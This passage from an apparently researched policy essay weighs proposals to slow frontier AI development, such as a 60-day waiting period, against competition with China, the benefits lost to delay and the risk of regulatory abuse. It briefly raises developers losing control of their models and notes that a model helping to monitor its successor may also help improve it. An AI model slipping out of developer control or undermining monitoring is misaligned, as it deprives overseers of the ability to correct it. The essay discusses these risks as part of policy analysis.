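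Anyone who shares his view of the odds will find that argument hard to answer. Amodei doesn't share it, and believes that a careful company at the frontier makes everyone safer. But the gap between 14 days and 60 still needs its own explanation, since Anthropic could have chosen any figure in between.

The word "significantly" may cause more trouble than the length of the wait. A company could train a series of models, each slightly better than the last, and claim that none was significantly more capable. Schelling described this problem of small steps, and it is why the assumption in the first row of the table is so generous. A rule like Westover's, based only on the date when a model finished training, would avoid this dispute, as would a version that Lifland and colleagues suggested in August, with a wait of perhaps nine months. Exceptions for safety work would remain a weak point under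 any of these rules, because a model that helps to monitor its successor may also help to improve it.

### Rivals, China and lost benefits

*Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (Rodriguez, 2026) explains that each week a company holds back, a competitor can win over its customers, investors and researchers. Anthropic's rivals did not wait for it in November. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) counts four Gemini 4 models from Google between mid-October and 18 November. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the American laboratories are rarely more than a few months apart. If a waiting period binds all of these laboratories, none of them loses ground to another by waiting, which is the best argument for putting it in a law.

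Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a hostile opinion piece, argues that pacing AI development is impossible because Chinese companies will never accept Western auditors. It cites Kimi K3.1 Pro, a Chinese open-weight model that came within 0.6 points of Astra on one index in November. When Amodei first called for a slowdown, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman warned against "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition". But China's own safety framework warns that AI shows a self-accelerating trend towards recursive self-improvement, so officials there seem to recognise the danger, though they reject Amodei's answer.

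How much of its lead the United States would lose by slowing down depends on how China keeps up. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not follow the Americans so closely. They train on the answers of American models, copy methods that others have shown to work, and sometimes obtain secrets. If the Americans slowed down, Chinese developers would lose some of the benefit of following them.

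But if China did not slow at all, a two-month delay to automated AI research would cut a lead of six or seven months to four or five. By the later milestone, the delay would be 3.5 to 5 months, leaving a lead of between one and 3.5 months. On these estimates, the legal waiting period would just about fit within the American lead, though with little to spare if Kimi's score is a better guide than ChinaTalk's. A slowdown of many years, which Lifland considers necessary to make the risk very small, could not fit. This is the main reason why he insists on an agreement with China and why Amodei rarely mentions one.

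Under a waiting period, a company could still sell a new model as soon as it was ready, even though its own researchers had to wait 60 days to use it. Foreign developers could spend those weeks learning from the model's answers. Delaying the release as well would prevent this, and ChinaTalk expects release delays to preserve the American lead or even widen it, but customers would also have to wait.

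Those customers would lose the benefits of delayed models. Amodei thinks AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and his own father died of an illness that became curable a few years later. If he is right, even a two-month delay would lead to preventable deaths. Rodriguez replies that nobody would lose the models they already have, and that science and medicine have barely begun to use them. This reply addresses the fear of a shutdown better than it addresses the needs of a patient waiting for a discovery that only a later model could make. The deaths caused by delay have to be weighed against those a catastrophe would cause, and reasonable people disagree enormously about how likely a catastrophe is.

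Another danger of a complete halt is that development later resumes from a worse position, which Leicht thinks would be a blunder. Chips and ideas can accumulate during a halt, so progress jumps when it ends and safety researchers get less time with each new model than they would have had without the halt. A speed limit mostly avoids this because development never stops. The hardwired pause deals with it by getting rid of the chips.

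### Who would hold the brake

All the legal proposals give somebody the power to hold back the most valuable products in the economy. Critics object to this power, and Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video company, made their favourite version of the argument in remarks quoted by Freedom Bunker. He argued that the regulator is the plan's single point of failure, and that Amodei devotes pages to aligning AI but none to aligning the officials who would control it.

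That is slightly unfair, since Amodei asks for a defined administrative process to prevent arbitrary or secret decisions. But the June directive against Anthropic's models showed that the worry has substance. Lifland accepts that there are "many huge problems" with a power to block models, but supports it because he trusts companies even less to weigh the risks of their own work. Simple limits have an advantage here, because an official can abuse the power to judge a safety case much more easily than the power to enforce a fixed 60-day wait.

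Other critics suspect Anthropic of writing rules that suit itself. Hot Air claims that the outside evaluators all belong to the same social and financial circle as the company. It cites their associations as evidence but identifies no biased finding, and METR had publicly disagreed with Anthropic about its research threshold weeks before. Hot Air also repeats a more concrete complaint that the company's lobbyists circulated sample legislation defining a frontier model as one trained with 10^25 operations, about a hundredth of what the leading models now use. That definition would burden many companies that Amodei says he wants to spare. A draft bill did leak in October, and UA.News reports that one of the company's lobbyists promised to revise it.

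Fist and Khan, of the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, argue that the government should build the option to slow AI development before deciding whether to use it. They find mixed evidence on whether AI will speed up AI research. Models are improving quickly at writing research code, but the signs of progress at choosing which experiments to run are less certain. In METR's simple forecast, AI does more than 99% of AI research tasks by 2032, but shortages of computation or data could keep overall progress at its present rate. If research does speed up, they fear that jumps like the one to Claude Mythos could come every week or even every day. Defenders would have less time to prepare, developers could lose control of their models, and one company could secretly gain a large advantage over everyone else.

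They therefore recommend steps that would do little harm if the fears proved exaggerated. Like Karnofsky's conditional promises, such steps can win support from people who disagree about the danger. They also address Leicht's fear of a blunt, improvised crackdown. Westover would object that preparation can become an excuse for waiting, and Lifland and colleagues think the government could order a slowdown today with almost no preparation, though it would be less effective and more expensive. The two positions conflict less than they appear to, because a cap and a waiting period would both require auditors who can tell what a company is using its computers for, and training them commits nobody to either policy.

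Any binding law faces a president who opposes pacing. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin counts at least 250 Democrats in the incoming House and 56 in the Senate. He thinks an AI bill could probably get the 60 votes it needs in the Senate, since concern about AI is about as common among Republican voters as among Democrats. Overriding a veto would take 67 senators and 290 representatives, which he considers very hard without weakening the rules until they are of little use. He sees better prospects for a narrower bill requiring companies to protect their model weights from China before they train anything more powerful. That would also be a safety gate, but one that testers could check by trying to steal the weights.
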